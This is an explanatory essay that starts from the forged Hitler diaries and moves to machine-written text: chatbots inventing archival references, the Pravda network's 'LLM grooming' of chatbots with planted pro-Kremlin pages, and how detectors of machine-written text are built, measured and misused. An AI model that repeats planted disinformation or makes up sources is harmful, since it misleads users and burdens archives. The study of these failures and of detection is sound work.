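On 22 April 1983 the West German magazine *Stern* announced that it had found Hitler's diaries. It had paid more than 9.3 million marks for 62 volumes, according to *Stern präsentiert die „Hitler-Tagebücher“ (April 1983)*, published by German History in Documents and Images. Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia, had written all of them.

The diaries came with a chain of custody. A plane carrying boxes out of Berlin had crashed in April 1945, and contacts in East Germany had supposedly kept the volumes and were now smuggling them west. The crash was real, since Hitler's pilot had described the flight in a memoir, and *Stern*'s reporter Gerd Heidemann and his colleague Thomas Walde found the crew's graves. But the graves confirmed only the part of the story that a forger could have read in the memoir. *Stern* had nobody who could connect the wreck with the books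 in its safe, and its staff avoided asking widely because they believed a leak would endanger the supplier's brother in East Germany.

In 1982 the magazine had the handwriting checked. Harris recounts in *Selling Hitler* that Walde's team cut a single page from one volume and submitted it with other papers from Kujau, without telling the experts that any diaries existed. Ordway Hilton, a retired examiner from the New York police, received two documents to test and seven comparison samples said to be in Hitler's hand. Three samples were photocopies from the West German Federal Archives. The other four were original documents from Heidemann's private collection, which Kujau had also forged.

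Hilton noticed that the cross-stroke of the "A" in "Adolf" slanted downward in the photocopies but was level in the originals. Because signatures change over the years and the originals were dated at least four years later, he gave the difference little weight and concluded that one person had written everything. A Swiss expert, Max Frei-Sulzer, also received the forged samples and reached the same conclusion.

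The forged samples cannot explain the whole failure, because a third examiner, from the police in Rhineland-Palatinate, worked only with genuine samples. Harris reports that this examiner still attributed three of Kujau's papers to Hitler "with a probability bordering on certainty".

Josef Henke, the archivist in charge of Nazi party records at the Federal Archives, wanted the paper and ink tested as well. In *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries*, he recalls sending nine sheets to the federal police in July 1982. By the following March, their expert suspected that at least one sheet contained whiteners unknown in Hitler's lifetime, and wanted a second opinion from a paper chemist. *Stern* announced the diaries before that opinion came. The archives received whole volumes only after the announcement. Government laboratories then found that the paper, binding and ink differed in age, and that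 none of them dated from the 1930s or early 1940s.

Henke and his colleague Klaus Oldenhage meanwhile examined the text separately, so that neither would influence the other. A newspaper reader of the time would have known almost everything in the entries. The two archivists then found that Kujau had copied from the Nazi party newspaper and from a collection of Hitler's speeches that Max Domarus had published after the war. Many of the mistakes in those sources reappeared in the diaries. Kujau had also misread Domarus. In 1937 Hitler sent Ritter von Epp a telegram congratulating him on the fiftieth anniversary of his joining the army, but in the diary von Epp congratulates Hitler on that anniversary, even though Hitler was only 48.

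Anyone who checked the diaries against Domarus without looking for copying would have found hundreds of matching dates and events, and might have taken them as confirmation.

A researcher can trace mistakes about the diaries in the same way. LLMpedia, an encyclopedia written by language models, has an entry that describes the diaries' old German script as anachronistic. Hitler did use that script, which is why Kujau had practised it. Other pages that repeat the error may well derive from that entry or from the same model.

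### When the "human" samples are machine-written

A detector also depends on comparison samples. Its developers need texts they know humans wrote, both to train it and to measure its false-positive rate. If they collect those texts from recent web pages, some will be machine-written, and the developers, like Hilton, will be treating false samples as genuine.

Suppose a detector really flags 90 percent of machine-written pages and 2 percent of human ones, but a tenth of the supposedly human test set is machine-written. It will flag 90 percent of that tenth and 2 percent of the rest, so its false-positive rate will appear to be 10.8 percent. In general, if *r* is the machine-written share of the "human" set, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the true false-positive rate, the measured rate is

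(1 − *r*)*f* + *rs*

The developers might then adjust the detector to flag fewer pages until the measured rate falls to 2 percent. That would be a bad mistake, because with *r* at 10 percent, the detector would catch at most 20 percent of the machine-written pages hidden in the test set. If those pages resemble the machine-written pages it encounters in use, it would miss at least 80 percent of those too.

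As Hilton's slanting cross-stroke suggests, the developers can sort their human samples by source and date and check whether the groups differ more than they should. Samples from crawls made before late 2022 are safer, though they may differ from newer pages in subject and style as well as authorship. The police examiner's error shows that a weak test can fail even when the samples are perfectly clean.

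### Requests for records that never existed

Language models also invent sources. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Important notice* warns that chatbots make up catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents, and even archive platforms. It adds that when staff can't find a record, it doesn't mean the organisation is hiding it. heise online's *AI* describes the Red Cross as the latest of a growing number of institutions to raise the problem publicly.

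Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* names two of the inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generated about 15 percent of the reference questions it receives by email. Some cite books or articles that don't exist, and others cite unique documents. Sarah Falls, who manages the library's work with researchers, told Vergano that it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. A published article should appear in many catalogues, so its absence from all of them is nearly conclusive, but a letter may exist in only one box, and someone may have misfiled it.

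Spennemann (2023), in *What has ChatGPT read?*, examined some early examples of invented references. One was an article on the archaeology of Guam, credited to two real researchers and to volume 7 of a real journal that had stopped at volume 5. In a list of ten "reputable" works on Australian archaeology, ChatGPT invented eight and gave the wrong year for the other two. Current models often look sources up instead of relying on memory, but archives still receive requests for invented references, like those in Virginia.

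Spennemann also found that every genuine reference ChatGPT gave appeared on Wikipedia or one of its sister sites, and took this as a strong sign that ChatGPT had learned at least some of them there. That is plausible, but well-known works are likely to be cited on Wikipedia anyway. A mistake found both on Wikipedia and in ChatGPT's answers would be better evidence.

An invented reference can spread once somebody publishes it. For example, a student puts it in an online essay, a blogger copies the essay's bibliography, and a model that later reads or searches both pages finds two sources that appear to agree. The ICRC advises people to look for archival references in published scholarship, but that works only if the scholars have seen the documents they cite.

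A reference to a nonexistent book can help an auditor trace copying, because two writers are unlikely to invent the same one by chance. But they could have got it from separate conversations with the same model. In Spennemann's tests, ChatGPT cited a real book's title as a chapter in one book, then, when it regenerated its answer, as a chapter in another book with different page numbers. Two web pages that give the same wrong page numbers are therefore more likely to share a published page as their source, though a model can repeat itself exactly.

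### Pages planted for models to read

Some publishers may want models to repeat their falsehoods. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) covered a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, on the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The sites write nothing themselves and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to The Decoder, one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, thought the network was aimed at chatbots more than at people, which fits that small audience. It called the tactic "LLM grooming".

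NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55 percent of responses, debunked them in 48.22 percent, and gave no real answer in the rest (infoDOCKET, 2025).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. In both Manchester and Bern, they put 13 prompts to four separate instances of each of four chatbots, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8 percent), and only four of those used the site to support the falsehood.

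Different prompts probably explain some of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. Their set included five NewsGuard prompts, three on widely debunked claims, and five on details too obscure for anyone to have debunked. The Pravda citations came from the NewsGuard prompts (14) and the obscure ones (20). They attribute these citations to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable material, and see little evidence of successful grooming.

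Like ten copies of the same page, the 416 answers are less evidence than they seem because many of them repeat one another. Three of the four chatbots gave the same verdict on a repeated prompt about 96 or 97 percent of the time, so asking again added little. The study has closer to 52 independent observations, one for each combination of prompt and chatbot, all collected on one day in April 2025.

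The two explanations also overlap. Anyone planting a story would do best to choose a subject that reliable sources ignore. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes grooming as an attempt to exploit these gaps, and Lawfare recounts how stories from the disinformation operation Storm-1516 pass through so many fringe sites that they end up in search results. We would therefore expect to find citations mainly on obscure subjects under either explanation, although this pattern suggests that few ordinary users will see them.

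In November 2025 a writer at the University of Technology Sydney retried two of NewsGuard's prompts. UTS (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Copilot called both stories false and linked to fact-checks. By then the publicity had helped fill the data void, so the retest can't show how the chatbots would have answered before anyone had debunked the stories.

None of these tests shows whether planted pages affect training. The chatbots could search the web, so they could link to a Pravda page even if it was in no training corpus. A corpus builder can still limit the risk by counting the whole network as one source. Exact copies are easy to group by their wording, but translations share no runs of words with the original, so the builder has to match them by the names, figures and mistakes they repeat.

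## Detecting machine authorship from wording

Matching names, figures and mistakes can show that two pages share a source, but not whether a person or a model wrote them. Most detectors of machine-written text belong to one of two families. Zero-shot detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, without learning from examples of machine-written text. Trained classifiers learn from thousands of texts labelled by origin.

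### Predictability and the Binoculars ratio

A language model processes a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surprise at a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so a token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. The average surprise over the whole text is the logarithm of its perplexity. Generated text tends to have a low average because models mostly produce tokens to which they assign a high probability.

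The subject of a text also affects its perplexity. If someone asks a chatbot for a story about a beekeeper who repairs submarines, the story will contain unusual combinations of words. A detector that doesn't have the request will measure high perplexity, even if the model wrote every sentence in its usual way.

Binoculars, which Hans and colleagues published in 2024, corrects for this by using two closely related models. At each position, the second model produces its own probabilities for the next token. The software then calculates how surprising the first model would find a token drawn from those probabilities. Averaged over the text, this gives the logarithm of the cross-perplexity, which is a baseline for how hard the passage is to predict. The score is

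*B* = log(perplexity) / log(cross-perplexity)

The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

| Text | Log perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written recipe | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| Machine-written beekeeper story | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| Human-written recipe | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.00 |

Perplexity alone would make the human recipe look more machine-like than the beekeeper story. The ratio groups the two machine-written texts together. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a standard Binoculars cut-off of 0.85, below which a text is flagged.

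### Classifiers that grade the amount of editing

Pangram, a commercial detector, is a trained classifier. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Pangram and two universities, describes how to train a classifier that grades machine editing on a continuous scale. The researchers started with human reviews, stories, news articles and educational web pages from before 2022. Three language models wrote a counterpart to each human text. Models also edited the human texts, following instructions from a list of 303 that ranged from "Fix any mistakes" to much heavier rewriting.

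Software then measured how much each edited version differed from its original. One measure compared numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. The other counted how many short phrases in the edited version had a close match in the original. Finally, the team trained a 24-billion-parameter language model to predict this difference from the edited text alone, because a corpus builder has no original to compare with.

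The phrase measure can't detect when a model shortens a report by deleting sentences, because every remaining phrase still matches the original. Neither measure shows who came up with the ideas.

*MixDetect* (2026) makes the grading finer by scoring each word. It measures how much of the text was edited (scope) and how heavily (intensity), then multiplies the two to get an overall magnitude. A text with 20 percent of its words heavily rewritten (intensity 0.9) and one with 90 percent lightly changed (intensity 0.2) would both score 0.18, but a builder might want to keep most of the first and treat the second differently. The overall scores rank texts much as EditLens does, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.94.

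*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" is 27 times as common in machine-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as common. A set of 14 general measures of style did not capture these patterns, but a classifier that takes the words themselves as input can use them.

### A limit that no detector can beat

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) explains why any detector will misclassify some texts. If human and machine sources are equally likely, a detector that has the exact probability of a text under each source should choose the source with the higher probability. It will still be wrong whenever the other source produced the text.

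How often that happens depends on the total variation distance between the two sources. If *P*ₕ(*x*) is the probability that the human source produces text *x*, and *P*ₐ(*x*) the probability that the machine source does, then

TV = ½ Σ |*P*ₕ(*x*) − *P*ₐ(*x*)|

where the sum runs over all possible texts. The smallest possible average error is

½ (1 − TV)

If the distance is 0, the sources are identical and the detector can only guess. If it is 0.8, even the best possible detector misclassifies 10 percent of texts. Error-free detection requires a distance of 1, which means the machine could never produce a text that a person might write.

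Longer texts are easier to classify because small differences add up. Suppose human and machine-written text differ only in one stylistic habit, which appears in 40 percent of machine-written sentences and 20 percent of human ones, independently from sentence to sentence. The best detector counts the sentences with the habit.

| Sentences in the text | Total variation distance | Smallest average error |
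|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.51 | 24% |
| 50 | 0.89 | 6% |
| 200 | 0.998 | 0.1% |

Detectors can still be useful despite the bound. Any overlap between human and machine text causes errors, but the bound doesn't specify the size of the overlap, which may be tiny for a long text. Schnell cites two compatible results: Sadasivan and colleagues showed that paraphrasing can make machine text much harder to detect, and Chakraborty and colleagues studied how much more text a detector needs when a difference remains. Developers can also deliberately make machine text more distinct from human text, for example by watermarking it.

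The table generously assumes that all humans have the habit in 20 percent of their sentences. A person who has it in 40 percent will look like a machine, and a longer sample will only strengthen the wrong result. Schnell points out that human writing has no single distribution, since a schoolchild in an exam writes very differently from a novelist on a fifteenth draft. Machine writing also varies with the model and the prompt.

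### Accuracy on ordinary pages

The best published figures for current detectors are the company's own, from *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026). The report gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041 percent, or about one human text in 24,000, and a false-negative rate of 0.34 percent for machine-written texts. It also gives an AUROC (the probability that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human one) of 0.9916. A detector with those two error rates would have an AUROC of at least 0.996 on the same texts, so the three figures can't all come from one set of texts and one score.

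An outside test supports the low false-positive rate. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages from the early crawls they used as a control, and it flagged two. An open detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages, nearly 8 percent, and Pangram 4 flagged none of those. If 1 percent of the pages in a collection were machine-written, about 99 percent of Pangram 4's flags would be correct, but most of the open detector's would be wrong. Any estimate based on the open detector therefore needs correcting.

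The more accurate detector is expensive. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) lists the standard price of Pangram 4.1 as $376 per 1,000 documents, or $376 million for a billion pages. General-purpose models from the leading companies now match trained detectors, and one, Sol, costs $27 per 1,000 documents. That is still $27 million for a billion pages, so a builder is more likely to test a sample or use a cheap open detector for the first pass.

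Detectors can also fall behind new models. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) describes a test using 100 human abstracts of scientific papers and counterparts written by several models. Shortly after GPT-5.4's release in March 2026, Pangram 3.2 rated 66 percent of that model's abstracts as fully human, though it made no mistakes on the human abstracts. A new version of Pangram in May did much better, probably because the company had added GPT-5.4's output to the training data. A dataset builder who keeps the texts can score them again after an update, so it helps to store the detector's version number with each score.

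A small test could easily have missed such a problem. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, both caught all 200 machine-written texts. But a detector that misses 1.5 percent of such texts has about a 5 percent chance of catching 200 in a row. Texts from older models, however many were used, would not have revealed the gap with GPT-5.4.

### Short and edited texts

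Short passages are harder to classify in practice as well as in theory. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026), deBoer describes being accused of using AI in a passage of about 300 words. Pangram rated the passage 100 percent machine-written and the whole essay containing it, about 5,000 words, 100 percent human, both with high confidence. When deBoer split the passage into smaller pieces, Pangram rated those human too.

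One writer's experience isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but the contradiction matters for corpora because builders often cut pages into pieces. They should score each page before cutting it. A builder who scores the pieces separately needs to measure the false-positive rate on human-written pieces of the same length.

In the EditLens tests, accuracy on edited text depended heavily on how much machine involvement the tester wanted to catch. The table gives the share of texts that each detector classified correctly when the goal was to catch any machine involvement, and when it was to catch only fully machine-written text.

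| Detector | Any machine involvement | Fully machine-written only |
|---|---|---|
| EditLens, trained on meaning | 93.8% | 96.4% |
| EditLens, trained on phrases | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Pangram, 2025 version | 80.7% | 92.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 69.1% | 90.6% |
| Binoculars | 68.6% | 31.4% |

The 2025 version of Pangram nearly always gave scores close to 0 or 1, so it had trouble with texts in between. The figures for Binoculars, together with the other statistics that Thai and colleagues report, match what a program would get by flagging every text. They therefore reflect the cut-offs chosen for this test more than how well Binoculars separates human from machine text. Most of the team worked for Pangram, which is another reason to want an outside comparison.

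The definition of machine text can affect the result as much as the choice of detector. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* counts any human text that has passed through a language model as machine prose, including a group of texts in which the model changed a median of 2 percent of the words. The detector Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. Scoring it on that group would be misleading, and the study does not do so. On the other three kinds of text, Pangram 4.1 averaged 97.5 out of 100.

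### Other languages and non-native writers

Detectors miss more machine-written text in other languages than in English. Visokay and colleagues found that, on the same non-English benchmark texts, Pangram 4 caught 71 percent of the machine-written ones and the open detector caught 36 percent. A multilingual corpus cleaned with either would keep a larger share of machine-written text in other languages than in English. Web corpora also contain many machine translations, lists of references and texts extracted from PDFs. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 excludes the first two from its intended uses and warns about errors introduced by PDF extraction.

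The best-known evidence of bias against non-native writers is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which Schnell recounts. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3 percent of the essays as machine-written, and all seven flagged the same 18. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6 percent, so machine editing made the essays look more human to the detectors. The detectors relied directly or indirectly on perplexity, and people writing in a second language may use a smaller vocabulary and more familiar constructions, which are easier to predict.

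Later detectors seem to do much better. Jiang and colleagues, also cited by Schnell, built detectors for essays from a graduate admissions test and found no bias against non-native writers. Pangram advertised zero false positives on 25,996 student essays, including some by English learners. The linguist Emily Bender objects in *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026) that a false-positive rate means little without the rate of misses, because a program that never flags anything also has no false positives. She adds that a perfect result often points to a mistake in the test, such as testing on texts from the training data.

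The first objection is somewhat weaker now, because other tests show that Pangram catches most machine-written text. The second is harder for outsiders to answer, because the essays come from an existing collection. If they were new to Pangram, the result would put the true rate for similar essays below about one in 8,700.

Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, reports that the blogger Cremieux ran 150 pre-2024 articles from the *Pan African Review* through Pangram, which flagged none. The share of flagged articles rose in 2024 and much faster in 2025 and 2026. If Pangram were reacting to the magazine's formal English, it should have flagged the older articles too. But a sample of 150 can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 2 percent, and it covers only one magazine.

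### Telltale leftovers in a benchmark

Benchmarks can make detection look easier than it is. *Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks* (Dingfelder and Riess, 2025) examines DetectRL, a popular collection of 56,000 entries. Many of its machine-written texts still began with the chatbot's introductory remarks, such as an announcement that an abstract with a certain number of sentences follows. Others were refusals to do the task. Simple pattern searches found such leftovers in 98.5 percent of the texts by a Claude model.

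Dingfelder and Riess tested whether detectors learned from these leftovers. They trained a classifier on the Claude texts, then put one of the introductory phrases in front of 560 human texts. The classifier labelled 492 of them machine-written. After they removed the leftovers from the training data and retrained it, it mislabelled only 16.

They warn that leftovers may inflate benchmark scores, but they found little sign of this when they tested a classifier on new subjects and models. After training on the original scientific abstracts, it had an AUROC of 0.878 on both the original and the cleaned versions of the other texts. So the classifier had learned something more general as well as the shortcut. The main problem was that anyone could make a human text look machine-written by adding one sentence.

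### Holding out a whole model family

A detector for training data has to work on text from models that its makers never tested. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) propose a test of this ability and a method that scores a whole corpus instead of single documents. Errors on individual pages partly cancel out over a corpus, and someone building a training set can use the score to decide whether a new batch of text needs a closer look.

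SynthSentry measures three things: the variety of words, how sharply the frequencies of rare phrases drop off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. It then calculates how far these measurements are from those of a clean reference sample:

*s* = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*))

Here *f* is the list of three measurements, *μ* is the list of their averages in clean text, and Σ is a table of how much they normally vary, separately and together. A gap between a measurement and its average counts for more if it is rare in clean text, and two measurements that usually move together don't count twice.

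In the test, Myakala and colleagues took text from one model family at a time and removed any scoring model from that family. Otherwise, a scoring model might detect text from a closely related model but do worse on all other text.

| Model that wrote the text | AUROC, all scoring models | AUROC, own family removed |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.806 | 0.823 |
| Pythia-70m | 0.972 | 0.892 |
| OPT-125m | 0.927 | 0.958 |
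| SmolLM2-135M-Instruct | 0.934 | 0.934 |

The last row doesn't change because none of the scoring models belonged to that family. Each figure is based on 12 human and 12 machine-written documents, and repeating the test with different random choices moved the results by 0.05 to 0.15, so the drop for Pythia could be chance. All four models that wrote the text were also tiny by current standards. The procedure is worth copying, but we can infer very little from these numbers about text from a 2026 model. Myakala and colleagues also haven't yet compared their method with Binoculars.

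SynthSentry flagged 21 percent of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic collections, against a target of 5 percent, when the same clean sample was used to define normal text and set the cut-off. Using a separate sample for the cut-off lowered the rate to 4.4 percent. These exact rates may not apply to real documents, because most of the supposedly clean collections were made from templates, but the need for a second sample almost certainly does.

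They also tried deleting the highest-scoring batches from a small mixed corpus. When they deleted 75 percent, more than the machine-made share, they began deleting human documents too. A model trained on the rest could recall five or six of eight planted facts, down from seven or eight.

### Human judges

Russell and colleagues (2025) found that people who often write with ChatGPT can identify machine-written text accurately and reliably without software. Thai and colleagues relied on that finding when they hired three people who read both human and machine-written text every day. The three compared pairs of edited texts and chose the one they thought a machine had changed more. Their choices agreed moderately well with each other and with software measurements of the distance between each text and its original.

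Knowledge of the subject may help less than familiarity with chatbots. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model only on texts from 1800 to 1875 and asked two English scholars to judge whether each of 20 passages was genuine. Ten came from novelists such as Dickens and Trollope and from parliamentary records, and the model had generated the other ten. One scholar identified all ten generated passages and the other identified six, but both also mistook 40 to 50 percent of the genuine passages for machine output.

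One reader rejected a passage by Trollope as "bad writing mimicking a known cadence". The other rejected Dickens because of the phrase "brick-and-mortar", which seemed to come from the age of Amazon but was already in use in the nineteenth century. Kocur avoided the same mistake with Polish words by checking each candidate in old newspapers. The scholar who missed four generated passages had accepted one of them because it was so boring.

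Grigorian and Yaghoobian describe the study, which had two judges and ten genuine passages, as exploratory. Four mistakes in ten is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. Together, the judges were right in 27 of 40 judgements, against 20 expected from guessing. The study does show how a judge can identify every machine-written text and still be a poor detector, by mistaking genuine passages for machine-written ones.

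### The Caine Prize dispute

In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with his story "The Blue Fighter". Days later, an article in *The Atlantic* suggested that the story was machine-written. Mutsaka (2026), in *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*, reports that the AI detector Pangram had rated all of the story as AI-generated except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI and said the story drew on his own family's life.

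The magazine defended its article in a statement to NPR (*A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, 2026). Pangram had rated the story almost 100 percent AI but all 25 previous winners 100 percent human, and the magazine thought it was in the public interest to raise the possibility that Pangram was right. The AI percentage is the share of the text that Pangram classifies as machine-written, not the probability that the author used a machine.

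Converting the score to a probability requires the false-positive rate for stories of this kind. The 25 earlier winners are the most relevant sample, but a detector that wrongly flags 11 percent of such stories would still flag none of the 25 about one time in twenty. Suppose, for illustration, that one prize-winning story in a hundred is machine-written. The probability that a flagged story is machine-written would then be about 8 percent if the false-positive rate were 11 percent, and over 99 percent if it were the 0.0041 percent that Pangram's developers report. The tests on old web pages and student essays make a rate as high as 11 percent look unlikely, but those texts weren't edited literary fiction, and nobody has published a large test on stories like this one.

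The prize's organisers looked for evidence outside the text. They interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that had first published the story, and an independent investigator examined the metadata of four drafts. On 11 November the Caine Prize announced that the drafts represented up to 27 hours of work, that they were written between April and June 2025, and that the review had found no evidence of generative AI. The award stands. Unlike the drafts, the publisher's documents and Kundizeza's correspondence with the poet who inspired the story provide evidence that doesn't depend only on the author's own files.

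Schnell divides an accusation of machine authorship into four steps, each inferred from the one before: the text resembles machine output, a machine produced it, this person used the machine, and this person broke a rule. A detector's score is evidence for the first step and sometimes the second. The later steps need drafts, witnesses and a rule that says what is allowed. The prize will require declarations about AI use for 2027.

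A detector with the same error rate for every group will still produce more false accusations against one group if people mostly test that group's writing. NPR notes that all the authors accused in that year's literary disputes were nonwhite, and Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, called this racism.

A corpus builder usually tests every document without accusing anyone, so a single mistake does much less harm. Wrongly deleting one story from a billion pages makes no noticeable difference to a model. But if a detector's mistakes were concentrated in Zimbabwean fiction, the corpus could lose much of it, and the writers would probably never find out, so they couldn't contest it.

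## How much of the web is machine-written

Researchers can use a detector to measure how common machine writing is in a large collection, even if it can't establish who wrote a particular prize-winning story. They need to know how often it mistakes human writing for machine writing and the reverse, but not which texts it mislabels.

### Correcting the count

The flagged pages are a mixture of machine-written pages that the detector caught and human pages that it flagged by mistake. If *p* is the true share of machine-written pages, and specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, then

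flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The imaginary detector, with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent, flagged 2.88 percent of a collection in which 1 percent of pages were machine-written. The correction gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), which is 0.0088 / 0.88, or 1 percent.

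The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the detector's false-positive rate and sensitivity are known. The false-positive rate matters most when machine-written pages are rare. Assuming a rate of 1 percent instead of 2 would give an estimate of 2.1 percent here, more than double the true share. Sensitivity matters more when machine-written pages are common. The same detector flagged 23.12 percent of the collection whose true share was 24 percent, and assuming a sensitivity of 70 percent would give an estimate of 31 percent.

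Web pages captured before 2022 can be used to measure a detector's false-positive rate, because nearly every flag on them is a mistake. Visokay and colleagues did this with 30 crawls from 2019 to 2021. They had set their main detector, an open version of Pangram, to flag 1 percent of the human texts in a benchmark. On the old web pages, it flagged 4.5 percent of those in English only and 28.5 percent of those in English and another language. An estimate that assumed a 1 percent false-positive rate would have counted most of these mistakes as machine writing.

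The rate also depended on the kind of page. Among English-only pages, it was 2.2 percent on .edu sites and 5.2 percent on .com sites. False flags tended to cluster by site, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. Visokay and colleagues therefore let the rate vary with a page's language, length, domain ending and position in the web's network of links.

Sensitivity has to be measured on benchmarks whose makers know which texts a model wrote, because old crawls contain almost no machine-written text. The open Pangram caught 72 percent of the machine-written English texts in RAID, a benchmark built largely with models from around 2023. It caught 94 percent of a set of essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a model, but did much worse in languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues left out benchmark texts that overlapped with the detector's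 training data. Keeping them would have raised the detector's apparent sensitivity on fully machine-written English from about 73 to 90 percent and lowered the estimated share of machine-written pages by roughly a fifth.

### About a quarter of the crawlable web

Visokay and colleagues scored 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dated January 2019 to August 2026. They sorted the domains in each crawl into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a domain. They took every domain in the top tier, about 900 per crawl, and random samples from the rest, then weighted the results to match the number of pages of each kind in the crawl. They included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which made up 58 percent of all captures.

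Their statistical model estimates the detectors' error rates and the share of machine-written pages together. Its estimate of the share for August 2026 is 23.6 percent, with a 95 percent credible interval from 22.9 to 24.4. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Pages in the August 2026 crawl | Machine-written |
|---|---|
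| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most linked-to tier | 11.6% |
| Least linked-to tier | 27.5% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

The top tier includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. The two bottom tiers, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, contain 99 percent of domains and about 70 percent of pages. These tiers account for 79 percent of the growth since December 2021.

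Some of these gaps could come from the mix of pages in each group. For example, government sites might have little machine-written text only because they are well connected. Visokay and colleagues tested this by giving every group the same mix of the other characteristics. The gap between .com and .gov narrowed from 23.6 points to 18.9, and the gaps between tiers and between languages barely changed. The adjusted .gov and .edu figures are less reliable because most of the combinations of characteristics used to calculate them, such as barely linked .edu sites in some languages, don't occur in the data. The difference between long and short pages is also doubtful, because detectors miss more machine writing in short texts and the model doesn't account for this.

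The overall level is less certain than the interval of 22.9 to 24.4 percent suggests. The estimate rests mainly on one detector, because the second, Binoculars, did hardly better than chance on real web pages and, in the latest crawls, flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the pages that the open Pangram flagged. The model also assumes that the detector's error rates changed only once, after 2021. In a small trial, Visokay and colleagues let the false-positive rate vary from crawl to crawl. In that version, part of the recent rise came from growing detector error, and the final estimate fell to between 9 and 22 percent. They couldn't determine from the data which version was right.

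The main version also seems to slightly overestimate the machine-written share. It puts the share at about 2 percent in December 2021, although the commercial detector Pangram 4 had flagged almost no pages from the early crawls. The ranking of groups is much more certain. In all 15 versions of the model that allowed the error rates to change once and the share to grow, .com pages had the highest share of any domain ending, .edu and .gov pages had the lowest, and the share rose steadily from the most linked-to tier to the least.

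### New pages and old ones

Much of a crawl consists of old pages that are still online, such as a recipe posted in 2009, and these lower the machine-written share. For the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the open Pangram detector on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls. It flagged 10 percent of the pages from July 2026. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, it flagged 35 percent, according to Pew's methodology. But only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a publication date in their code, and these probably include a larger share of blog posts and news articles than the rest.

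Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, reached the same figure for an earlier date. They took the Internet Archive's oldest copy of each page in a sample of English sites and scored the longest paragraph if it had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, Pangram rated about 35 percent as machine-written or machine-assisted. The archive sometimes first captures a page years after publication, so the sample included some older pages, which would make the figure too low for new writing.

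The highest estimate comes from the marketing agency Graphite, whose *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that about half of new English articles are mainly machine-written. The share reached 36 percent a year after ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors, which wrongly flagged between 1.4 and 1.8 percent of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 2 percent or fewer of the articles Graphite had generated for testing. Correcting for error rates like these lowers the estimate from 49.9 to 49.6 percent.

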